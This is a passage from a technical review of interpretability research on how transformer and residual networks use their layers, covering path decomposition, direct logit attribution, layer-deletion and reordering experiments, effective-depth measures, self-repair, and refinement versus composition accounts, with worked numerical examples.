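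With skip connections, one path always carries the original tokens past every layer. Dong and colleagues show that the output can therefore keep all the differences between tokens at any depth. Their example is a network whose attention layers all output zero, so it doesn't show how trained networks behave. Their upper bound for networks with skip connections is too loose to be informative, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

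Dong and colleagues infer from the collapse theorem that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. This inference has a gap, because the doubly exponential rate requires the attention patterns to flatten as the tokens become alike, and skip connections keep the tokens distinct. Later layers can therefore still have sharp patterns, which a long path multiplies together. The product may average tokens towards one another at an ordinary exponential rate, as in the 70/30 example, or not at all. For example, a head that attends only to the previous token moves each token's vector to the next position without mixing it with any other.

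### Scoring paths by length

Dong and colleagues therefore also tested the claim directly, on three tasks:

| Task | What the model predicts | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy from paths of length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A random yes/no label for each token in 500 sentences | 6 | 2 | Above 0.8 |
| Sorting | The place of each of 8 letters in alphabetical order | 6 | 2 | Above 0.6 |
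| Convex hull | Which of 10 points in a plane lie on the outer boundary of the set | 6 | 3 | Above 0.65 |

They trained each model normally, with all its heads active. They then applied their measure of path effectiveness, which uses only the normalised sum of a random set of paths of one length. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes.

Dong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as path length increased, and that the longer paths did little better than guessing. On the convex hull task, where one answer is more common than the other, the baseline was to always give the common answer. The gap between short and long paths was smaller on this task, but the results for long paths varied much more. The direct path was useless on all three tasks, probably because it can't use information from other tokens. Dong and colleagues saw the same decline in models of other sizes,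 and they concluded that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths.

These scores show that long paths can't do the task alone. They don't show what long paths add to short ones, and the difference can be large. Consider a model that has to choose between two answers in 100 cases:

- The short paths favour the right answer by 1 point in 80 cases and the wrong answer by 1 point in the other 20.
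- The long paths favour the right answer by 2 points in those 20 cases. In the other 80, they favour the right answer by 0.1 in 30 and the wrong one by 0.1 in 50.

The short paths alone are right in 80 of the 100 cases, and the long paths alone are right in 50, which is chance. Added together, they are right in all 100. Scoring each path length separately would make the long paths look useless, even though they correct every mistake the short paths make.

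Sampling creates a further problem because some lengths have many more paths than others. A model with six layers of two heads has 12 paths of length one, 160 of length three and 240 of length four. A random sample of ten paths of each length therefore includes most of those of length one but only about 6% of those of length three. If the useful information is spread across many long paths, or if some long paths cancel errors in others, a small sample will miss this. Larger samples reduce the problem, but even a complete set of long paths would still be scored without the short paths that normally operate alongside them.

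The short paths also benefit from layers they don't pass through. In the decomposition, a path of length one through a head in layer 6 uses that head's attention pattern from the full run, which the five earlier layers helped determine. The path's accuracy is therefore not what a one-layer network would achieve.

The procedure of Elhage and colleagues would be a better test for these models, because it keeps the short paths and measures how much adding paths of the next length improves the result. It takes eight runs for six attention layers. It still would not measure how earlier layers affect the attention patterns, but it would show whether the long paths correct the short ones.

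### Direct-path scores miss most of what early layers do

Researchers who want to know what one head contributes often use a shortcut called direct logit attribution. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix and read off which tokens it promotes. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as

U·a + U·R(a)

where a is the head's output and R(a) is what all the later layers compute. The first term is the head's direct effect and the second is its indirect effect. The formula leaves out the final normalisation. Because the stream is a sum, the direct effects of the embedding and of all the heads and MLPs add up exactly to the logits, apart from normalisation and constants.

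Measuring a head's direct effect on the logits works best for late layers. In a 12-layer model, the output of a head in the last layer can reach the logits by two routes, directly or through the final MLP. The output of a head in layer 1 can go through or skip each of the 23 later sublayers, counting attention and MLPs separately. That makes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, routes, and the direct effect covers only one of them.

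In the "Ada Byron" example, the previous-token head has a direct effect of zero because its labels don't raise any logit, but the prediction fails without it. A low direct effect is therefore weak evidence that an early head is unimportant.

A high score can also be misleading. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* describes clean-up, in which later heads and MLPs remove information that only the early layers needed. Suppose an early head writes a vector that happens to raise the logit of "Paris" by 3, and a later head removes that vector. The scores suggest that the early head strongly promotes "Paris" and the later head strongly suppresses it, but their effects cancel. Deleting the early head would also eliminate the later head's score, because the later head would have nothing to remove.

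Elhage and colleagues had already suspected something like clean-up, because the heads and neurons of a large model produce far more information than the residual stream has dimensions to carry. They found some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, as expected if those neurons delete what they read. Clean-up would make any division of the output by path length hard to interpret. The direct path from the early head to the logits contributes +3 and the longer path through the later head contributes −3, so an analysis that counts only the direct path overstates the early head's effect. Fagnou and colleagues suspected a similar cancellation when their gradient method diverged on a transformer.

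*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tests this shortcut. It uses contributions to the logits to find heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, and checks the robustness of the direct path with a tuned lens. A tuned lens is a learned translation from the stream at an intermediate layer into the form that the final layer would produce. It can correct for the usual effect of later layers on the stream at one position, but it can't show that a later head will carry information from there to another position, because it works on each position separately. The label that the previous-token head writes at "Byron", which the induction head uses at the final "Ada", would still look unimportant.

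### MLPs and larger models

The exact division into paths does not extend through the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, because their neurons are nonlinear. With frozen attention patterns, the routes from the tokens to a neuron's input are still linear, as are the routes from its output to the next MLP or to the logits. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes the last MLP layer relatively easy to study, because each neuron there affects the logits linearly.

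One could also freeze the MLPs. A ReLU neuron, for example, either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so recording which neurons are active in the full run and holding them in that state makes the whole MLP linear, apart from constants. The transformer's output would then divide exactly among its paths. But earlier layers determine which neurons are active, just as they determine the attention patterns, so freezing the neurons would make the short paths seem to depend even less on other layers. An exact division is therefore a poor guide to how much the layers depend on one another, because freezing more of the network makes the division more exact but hides more of that dependence.

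There is little evidence for language models of practical size. Elhage and colleagues made their order-by-order measurement on a two-layer model without MLPs, and Dong and colleagues got their accuracy scores from six-layer models trained on toy tasks. Dong and colleagues also included GPT-3 in their comparison of path lengths, but they only counted its paths. Chen and colleagues applied their jet expansions to several GPT models and to OLMo-7B, but they used them to follow selected paths, not to add up the contributions at each length.

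Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the logits or the loss by path length for a full-size language model with its MLPs. Two-layer results are a poor guide to larger models, because the longest paths in a two-layer model go through only two heads. Elhage and colleagues found that larger models contain many induction heads, which rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A large model's prediction can therefore appear to come from a single head but depend on several layers in sequence.

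## What happens when layers of a language model are skipped?

Researchers have often repeated the ResNet lesion experiments on language models, deleting or reordering layers and measuring how much performance drops. A layer here is an attention sublayer together with its MLP, and skipping it leaves the residual stream unchanged.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applies Veit and colleagues' deletion test to transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

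Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger test on four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, an open family made for research, with 12 to 48 layers each. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each layer with the next one. On a million tokens of text, they measured how often the altered model ranked the same token first as the original model.

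Models with deleted or swapped layers kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the model's predictions and spread probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

Removing one layer, even from the middle of the network, can change anywhere from 5% to more than 25% of predictions. This seems worse than in the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference. But the two results are only loosely comparable, because the top candidates in next-token prediction are often nearly tied, so a small change can alter which one ranks first.

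The first layer probably matters so much because it works as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, the attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. Skipping the first layer gives all later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. When layers 10 and 11 change places, layer 11 runs without layer 10's output, and layer 10 runs with layer 11's output added to its input. If both still add nearly the same vectors, their sum barely changes. Lad and colleagues take the result as evidence that some of the operations in a forward pass can run in either order.

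They also suggest, following Veit and colleagues, that skip connections let training form ensembles of fairly shallow subnetworks. As with ResNets, this doesn't explain why deleting the first layer breaks the model when deleting a middle layer doesn't, since either deletion removes half the paths.

### Removing up to half the layers

Engineers would like to remove many layers at once, since a model with half the layers takes much less compute to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tried this on seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they compared the residual stream before and after every run of n consecutive layers, and deleted the run that changed its direction the least. They sometimes then trained the model a little more on ordinary web text, which they called "healing".

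They tested the pruned models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four possible answers each. Accuracy stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, and then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The point of collapse depended on the model:

| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
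| Qwen family | about 20% |

The figure that people usually quote, half the layers, therefore comes from the most robust family. Healing raised the thresholds slightly.

Pruning can make a model's predictions worse without lowering its MMLU score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and pruning cuts this to 40%, with the other three options at 20% each. The model still gets the question right, but its loss on that answer rises from 0.51 to 0.92. Gromov and colleagues found that, after healing, the loss on next-token prediction rose slowly and steadily with every layer they removed, both while MMLU accuracy held up and when it collapsed.

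The accuracy of Llama-2-70B fell with any amount of pruning on two other tasks, GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage). One possible reason is that small errors add up when a model writes many tokens before it answers, as it does on GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues checked this by having the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions too, and accuracy stayed flat as before. They concluded that deep layers may matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. The check is weak because the unpruned model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it didn't.

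The layers that were easiest to remove were mostly deep ones, apart from the final layer. Gromov and colleagues also tried simply deleting the deepest layers except the last. The pruned model performed badly without healing, but with healing it nearly matched the more careful method. These results don't show that an unaltered model can do without its deep layers, because the remaining layers had to adjust to the removal.

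Gromov and colleagues explain the robustness this way: if each deep layer changes the residual stream only slightly, the layer after a deleted block receives nearly the same input as before. A reviewer offered the same explanation for the ResNet lesions, and it doesn't require an ensemble.

### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went beyond deleting layers and rearranged the middle layers of Llama2-7B (32 layers in total) and BERT-Large (24). They left the first and last few layers alone because those were not robust to such changes. They did not retrain the Llama model, and they tested it on five tasks, with scores scaled so that guessing gets 0 and the intact model gets 1.

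Each rearrangement leaves a different set of paths through the middle of the network. The table lists the rearrangements from most to least harmful. Its middle column gives an interpretation in terms of paths, which Sun and colleagues don't use.

| What happens to the middle layers | Sequences of middle layers that remain | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the centre layer replace them | Repeats of one layer only | Worst; soon falls to guessing |
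| Skipped | None | Second worst |
| All run on the same input, and the model averages their outputs | Single layers only | Less than skipping |
| Run in reverse | Every combination, but backwards | Less again |
| Run in random order | Every combination, about half of the pairs in the right order | Second least |
| Run side by side, three times over | Up to three layers in a row, in any order | Least |

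The swaps in the ResNet experiments put at most 8% of the pairs of blocks in the wrong order, while a reversal does this to every pair. A reversed middle section does better than no middle section, which is good evidence that many of these layers contribute something useful without the layers that normally come before them. The layers are not interchangeable, though, since repeating one of them was worse than leaving all of them out.

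Running M middle layers in parallel and averaging their outputs is close to a direct test of short paths, because no signal passes through two of those layers in a row. The average equals the shared input plus 1/M times the sum of what the layers add, so each layer acts at only 1/M of its usual strength. The model still performed better this way than when the layers were skipped.

Looping this arrangement three times helped further, possibly because some layers contribute only when earlier ones have prepared the input, which is why Sun and colleagues tried it. But looping also strengthens each layer's contribution, since three passes add roughly 3/M of its output instead of 1/M. The best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to M, as expected if weakened contributions were the main problem, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

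When the layers ran side by side, scores fell steeply on GSM8K but gradually on the other tasks. Sun and colleagues infer that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers than tasks where general meaning is enough. They count HellaSwag among the less sensitive tasks, whereas Gromov and colleagues use it as an example of reasoning that pruning damages immediately. The maths results of the two studies agree, but the studies used different models and removed different layers, so the label "reasoning" alone doesn't predict on which tasks performance will drop.

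The layers a model can do without may also vary with the input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) studies models that skip or repeat layers separately for each input. The models almost always used the earliest layers. Smaller models mostly skipped a narrow band of middle layers, while larger ones skipped layers across the middle and the end.

### Measuring which layers depend on which

Accuracy after deleting a layer shows how much the model loses, but not whether later layers were using that layer's output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, on 10 random maths problems from GSM8K. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to missing layers.

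They first ran the model normally and recorded c_l, the vector that each layer l adds to the residual stream. Then they skipped one earlier layer, s, let the change carry through the rest of the network, and recorded the new vectors c̄_l. The relative change in layer l is

‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference is (0, 3), and the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that layer l did exactly what it would have done anyway. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and all 10 problems. They also measured how far the skip moved the model's output probabilities.

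Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers computed. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on later layers but changed the output probabilities about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but work mostly independently of one another.

This means that the late layers contribute mainly through many parallel paths, each passing through only one late layer. These paths are short only within the second half of the network. The input to each late layer is built up by some forty earlier layers, and the early layers depend on one another, so a full path from input to output could still pass through forty layers or more.

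### The effect on later tokens

A layer can also affect predictions for later tokens, because attention in the layers above it copies information forward. To isolate this effect, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured changes only after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the layers in the second half refine the current prediction and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

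Some of this decline follows from the architecture. The last layer's output at one token can't reach later tokens because no attention layer comes after it, and the second-to-last layer's output can reach them only through the last layer's attention. A drop in influence near the top is therefore expected, but this can't explain why the influence would drop as early as the middle of an 80-layer model.

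The experiment also kept the text fixed, so "little effect on the future" applies only to information that stays inside the network. When a model writes its own text, the late layers help to choose the next token, and every later prediction depends on that token.

Other measurements also changed at the same depth. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution was fairly large compared with the residual stream, and many layers wrote vectors that pointed partly against it. Csordás and colleagues interpreted this as erasing information. Around the middle, the contributions became smaller and began to point along the stream. Predictions read from the stream with the logit lens also started to approach the model's final prediction at about this depth.

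These measurements are partly related to the skipping test. If a late layer adds a vector only a twentieth as long as the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by only a twentieth, and that layer's output will usually change little too. Late layers may therefore look independent of each other partly because each one changes the stream only slightly.

### Ten problems and a maximum

Csordás and colleagues kept the maximum because some late layers might matter only in rare computations, which an average over all tokens would hide. Using the maximum makes the negative result for the late layers stronger, since no token in the ten problems changed those layers much.

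This weakens the positive result for the early layers. If an early layer strongly changed a later one at only one token in a thousand, the two would appear as closely linked as layers that interact at every token. The value can also be large because the later layer happened to add almost nothing in the normal run, since the formula divides by that amount. The contrast between the two halves is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

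Ten maths problems are also very little text. They can't show what late layers do in code, translation or long documents, and a maximum taken over examples tends to rise as more are added. A late layer that mattered for only one token in a hundred thousand would probably have gone unnoticed.

The pattern did hold in other models, which matters more than the precise values. Csordás and colleagues found it in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, in the version of the 70B model tuned to follow instructions, and, less clearly, in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The numbers give the parameters in billions.)

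In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to process each token independently until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information from earlier tokens, much of it through a single layer. After that point, nearly all the earlier computation mattered. The late layers still had less effect on later predictions, but the rule that a model's first half builds and its second half refines doesn't describe Qwen 3 32B well.

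*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skipping test to language models trained on protein sequences. In these models too, the effects of skipping came mainly from the early and middle layers as model size increased. In ESM3, however, skipping the earliest layers had the least effect.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step has to wait for the result of the previous one, so a problem with more steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. For each layer l, they averaged its effect on all later layers at later tokens, which gave an importance e_l. The score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

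d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

For example, in a four-layer model with importances 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, d is 3.8/2.0, or 1.9. If the last layer's importance were 0.9, d would rise to about 2.4.

In both the Llama and the Qwen 3 models, the score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of linked facts on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of them. The score for each level came from 20 random examples.

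The maximum is a poor choice for this test. Suppose a deep layer mattered in one of the 20 easy problems and in 15 of the 20 hard ones. The maximum would be about the same for both groups, so the depth score would not reflect the fifteenfold difference. Difficulty levels are also only a rough guide to the number of steps, because a problem can be hard for other reasons.

In a separate test that did not use the score, Csordás and colleagues took individual questions, replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average, uninformative vector, and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the Llama models, then stopped mattering at about the same layer. If the models had worked through the sum one step at a time, the numbers for later steps should have stayed important for longer. The Qwen 3 models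 used more of their layers, but the numbers for later steps did not stay important for longer in them either.

Layers can still build on one another. Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, and found scattered pairs of layers with strong direct links, sometimes far apart. One would expect mechanisms like induction heads to produce such pairs. But the researchers did not find a chain of linked layers that grows longer as the problem gets longer.

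### Deep models as stretched shallow ones

Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth predicted higher benchmark scores, even after they controlled for layer width. The extra layers could be computing something new or spreading the same computation over smaller steps.

Csordás and colleagues compared two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's, 1,344 maps in all. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would match layer 24 of the large model better than it would match the large model's layer 14. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

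The evidence for this is thinner than for the skipping results. It comes from only one pair of models, because the maps took 80 days of GPU time. Any two good language models start with the current token and finish with a prediction of the next, so their early states should resemble each other, and so should their late ones. That alone would produce a diagonal pattern. New computations in the larger model would show up in the part that the maps fail to predict, and the position of the best match doesn't measure how large that part is.

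Csordás and colleagues also tested whether training is responsible. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic questions used more layers for later steps, unlike the large pretrained models. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers repeatedly, and stronger still when training did not require the model to predict the questions, which are mostly random. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same arithmetic changed only the last one or two tokens before the answer. These conclusions rest on inspecting four examples by hand. If they hold, transformers can learn to use more layers for longer problems, but training on general text doesn't teach them to.

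### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this kind of analysis into numbers that one can compare across models. They define effective depth in three ways:

- the layer at which contributions switch, on average, from pointing against the stream to pointing along it
- the layer at which the logit lens has covered half the distance to the final prediction, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions
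- the first layer at which more than 30% of the logit lens's top five tokens match the final top five

They applied all three to the Qwen-2.5 family. The table shows each effective depth as a share of all layers for the base models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Switch in direction | Half the distance | Top-five match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B (maths version) | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
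| 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays stable as models grow, so a larger model has more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. "Stable" fairly describes most of the table, but two columns drift upwards, as they acknowledge for the logit lens. The comparison covers only three depths, and the two smallest models had extra training on maths that the others lacked. Still, the results count against the idea that effective depth is capped at a fixed number of layers.

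The three definitions of effective depth give different estimates of how much of the network is idle. If it is defined by the top-five match, only two to four layers come after it, which seems too few to call a waste of depth. If it is defined by the switch in direction, more than a quarter of the layers come after it, and more than half do in the 7B model. All three definitions mark where some change occurs, not how many layers the model needs.

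Hu and colleagues then compared the base models with versions that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions had no greater effective depth. On GSM8K, the effective depth of the 32B version was slightly lower than that of its base model by all three definitions. Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to longer written solutions. The model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, so a long solution allows many steps in sequence even if the effective depth of each pass doesn't increase.

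Harder tasks made little difference either. The 32B base model's effective depth, measured by the switch in direction, was layer 43 on HellaSwag and layer 46 on both GSM8K and AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest. By the half-distance measure, it was layer 60 on HellaSwag, 57 on GSM8K and 59 on AIME.

Single entries can be badly wrong. The half-distance measure gives the smallest reasoning model an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, but 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues say that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable and that the field needs better ones. Differences of three or four layers between models or tasks are therefore too small to interpret.

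### When later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that deleting a layer often changes how the rest of the network behaves, contrary to what all these deletion tests assume. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. They compared each attention sublayer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they replace the sublayer's output with one from a different prompt and let the later layers react.

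For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention sublayer, another a few layers later often contributed more than usual, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top token also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in that logit.

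Suppose an attention sublayer normally adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. After its removal, a later attention sublayer adds 0.8 more than before and the MLPs subtract 0.6 less, so the logit falls by only 0.6. A deletion test would therefore measure less than a third of what the sublayer contributes in the intact model. If later layers generally compensate like this, the small losses in deletion experiments understate how much a layer normally contributes, though they are still a fair measure of how well the model performs without it.

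Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and found that later layers compensated for the loss in several model families. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, and removing the head improved the prediction.

Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without any change in the outputs of other attention heads or MLPs. Before the final decoding step, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining logit grows. If the logit of the right token is 10 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit gains about 0.2, which would offset two-fifths of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Replacing a head's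 output with zeros, as Lad and colleagues did with whole layers, can change the divisor more than replacing it with the head's output on another text.

Self-repair shows that the network has spare routes, and Lad and colleagues cite it in support of the ensemble view. But the members of an ordinary ensemble don't change their outputs when one of them is removed. In self-repair, the later layers respond to what is missing, so they must depend on the earlier layer's output, at least indirectly.

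Self-repair also affects the measure of Csordás and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. If layer 60 compensates for a skipped layer 40, its contribution changes, and the measure counts this as a dependence even if layer 60 would not have used layer 40's output in a normal run. Self-repair is therefore unlikely to explain the low values among the late layers. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs compensated strongly after layer 23 of 32 was disabled, which seems to conflict with the finding that late layers barely respond to one another. Both results may hold, because McGrath and colleagues measured only the logit of one token, and a change that is small compared with a layer's whole output can still have a large effect on that logit.

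Layers also partly undo one another's work when none are skipped. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to write a vector that pointed partly against the one written by the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would have a similarity very close to zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

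Deleting a layer in such a model also removes the need for the next layer's correction, so the output changes less than the size of the deleted contribution would suggest. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, two of the families that Lad and colleagues studied. GPT-2's robustness to deletion must therefore have another cause.

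## Do layers average, refine or build on one another?

Deletion tests show that a trained residual network can lose many of its layers and still work, but they don't show what those layers were doing. Researchers have proposed three accounts. Under averaging, many layers attempt the same computation with different errors, and adding up their results cancels much of the error. Under refinement, an early layer produces a rough estimate and each later layer improves it. Under composition, a later layer uses an earlier layer's result to compute something it could not have computed alone.

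Suppose three blocks have to work out (3 × 4 − 2) × 2, which is 20:

- With averaging, each block attempts the whole sum. They get 18, 23 and 19, which average to 20. Without the second block, the average is 18.5.
- With refinement, the first block gives 15, the second adds 4 and the third adds 0.8, for a total of 19.8. Without the second block, the third receives 15 and may supply most of the missing amount itself.
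- With composition, the first block computes 12, the second subtracts 2 and the third doubles the result. Without the second block, the third doubles 12 and gets 24.

The accounts make different predictions about trained networks:

| | Averaging | Refinement | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a layer | Slightly more error, whichever layer goes | Slightly more error, except that the first layer matters a lot | Failure wherever a later layer needed the result |
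| Reordering layers | Little effect | Little effect among neighbours, more over long distances | Failure |
| Size of each layer's update | Similar across layers, and smaller in deeper networks | Shrinks as the estimate settles, and smaller in deeper networks | No general rule; large where a layer replaces old features |
| Adding layers | Errors cancel better, with diminishing returns | Finer steps, with diminishing returns | New abilities, mainly on problems with more steps |

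The lesion results don't settle whether layers average, refine or build on one another. Most deletions do little damage, as averaging and refinement both predict, but deleting a language model's first layer severely damages it, which fits refinement or composition. Different layers can also work in different ways, so more than one account can be true of the same network.

### Refining the same features

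In 2016, Greff and colleagues proposed an alternative to the ensemble view, which they called unrolled iterative estimation. They asked how a block could work in an ensemble of subnetworks if each subnetwork gave it a different input. In their account, the blocks within a stage all refine estimates of the same features, so deleting one block makes the next block's input less accurate but doesn't change what that input represents. The network would move to a new level of representation only between stages, so the stages would build on one another.

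They turned this into a testable condition. Let A be a feature's value at the end of a stage, and a its value after some earlier block. The difference a − A should average zero over all images. If the final values on two images are 4 and 6, earlier estimates of 3 and 7 meet the condition, but 3 and 5 don't, because both are too low.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The average difference was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The last stage, which has only three blocks, underestimated the final values.

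This is weaker support than it seems. As Greff and colleagues note, batch normalisation already pushes a block's average output towards zero. The shrinking spread may not mean much either, if the output of each stage's last block was used in place of the unknown final value. The spread must then reach zero at that block, and even a random walk gets closer to its end point as it nears its last step. Jastrzębski and colleagues found better evidence in two of their four networks, where later blocks changed their input much less than early ones.

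Greff and colleagues also reproduce pictures of what one filter responds to across three successive blocks. Of the nine image patches that activated it most strongly after the first block, three showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. The filter became more selective but still responded to the same kind of feature, as expected if layers refine features, though this is a single example.

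Refinement can itself be a form of averaging. Greff and colleagues derive the highway network, an older design with skip connections, by asking how a layer should combine the old estimate of a feature with a new one to minimize the error. If the two errors are independent, with variance 1 for the old estimate and 4 for the new one, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has variance 0.8, lower than either alone. The later block can therefore improve the estimate without detecting what was wrong with it.

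Greff and colleagues also ran an experiment in which adding to an estimate wasn't enough. They put different kinds of layer inside a small language model that builds each word from its characters. Four residual layers gave a perplexity of 91.3, hardly better than the 92.6 of a plain version without skip connections. Highway layers, which can erase part of their input, reached about 79. Greff and colleagues suggest that this task requires the network to replace some features depending on others, which addition alone handles badly.

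### Do the updates lower the loss?

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a more precise meaning, in which each block moves the network's state in a direction that reduces the loss. Let h be the state that enters a block, F(h) the block's output, and 𝓛(h) the loss if the final classifier read h directly. For a small F(h),

𝓛(h + F(h)) ≈ 𝓛(h) + F(h) · ∂𝓛/∂h

The last term is the dot product of the block's output and the gradient. When the output points against the gradient, this term is negative and the loss falls. Jastrzębski and colleagues apply the formula to each block in turn to approximate the final loss as the starting loss plus one such term per block. Training reduces this sum, which tends to make the blocks' outputs resemble gradient descent steps on the state instead of on the weights.

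The approximation depends on small steps. Suppose the state is the single number 3 and the loss is (h − 5)², which is 4. The gradient is −4. For a block that adds 0.5, the formula gives a change in loss of −2, and the actual change is −1.75. For a block that adds 4, the formula gives −16, but the state overshoots to 7 and the loss is still 4.

They then measured the cosine similarity between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of residual network. The similarity was negative for every block, and more negative for later ones. The last blocks mostly corrected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. Those corrections raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

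*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same measurement on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in size, but nearly all the measured values were below −0.0006. The vectors had over 8 million entries, and only 5% of random pairs of that length have a cosine similarity below −0.0006.

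The result supports refinement, but it may not be evidence against composition. In the formula, the classifier acts directly on the state, so a negative term means the block has improved the running prediction. Ordinary backpropagation computes a different gradient, which passes through all the later layers. By that gradient, a previous-token head that writes a label for an induction head also lowers the loss, even though the label doesn't improve the running prediction. The gradient measured in the early stages of a ResNet must be the backpropagated one, because the final classifier can't take a state of that size as input.

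Decoding a prediction after each layer tests refinement more directly. With the tuned lens, these predictions usually improved with every layer and moved smoothly towards the final prediction. A lens trained for one layer lost a modest amount of accuracy on nearby layers and more on distant ones, so the representation drifts and the layers don't all refine an estimate in one fixed format.

Successive predictions can improve gradually without resembling each other. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a "Guess-then-Refine" process in which the top-ranked predictions after the early layers are mostly common words, and later layers replace many of them with words that fit the context. This is a looser sense of refinement than that of Greff and colleagues, because replacing one word with another changes the estimate rather than sharpening it. The early guesses may also partly reflect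 the method used to read them out, since a trained lens that gets little information about the context does best by predicting common words.

### Running the same block again

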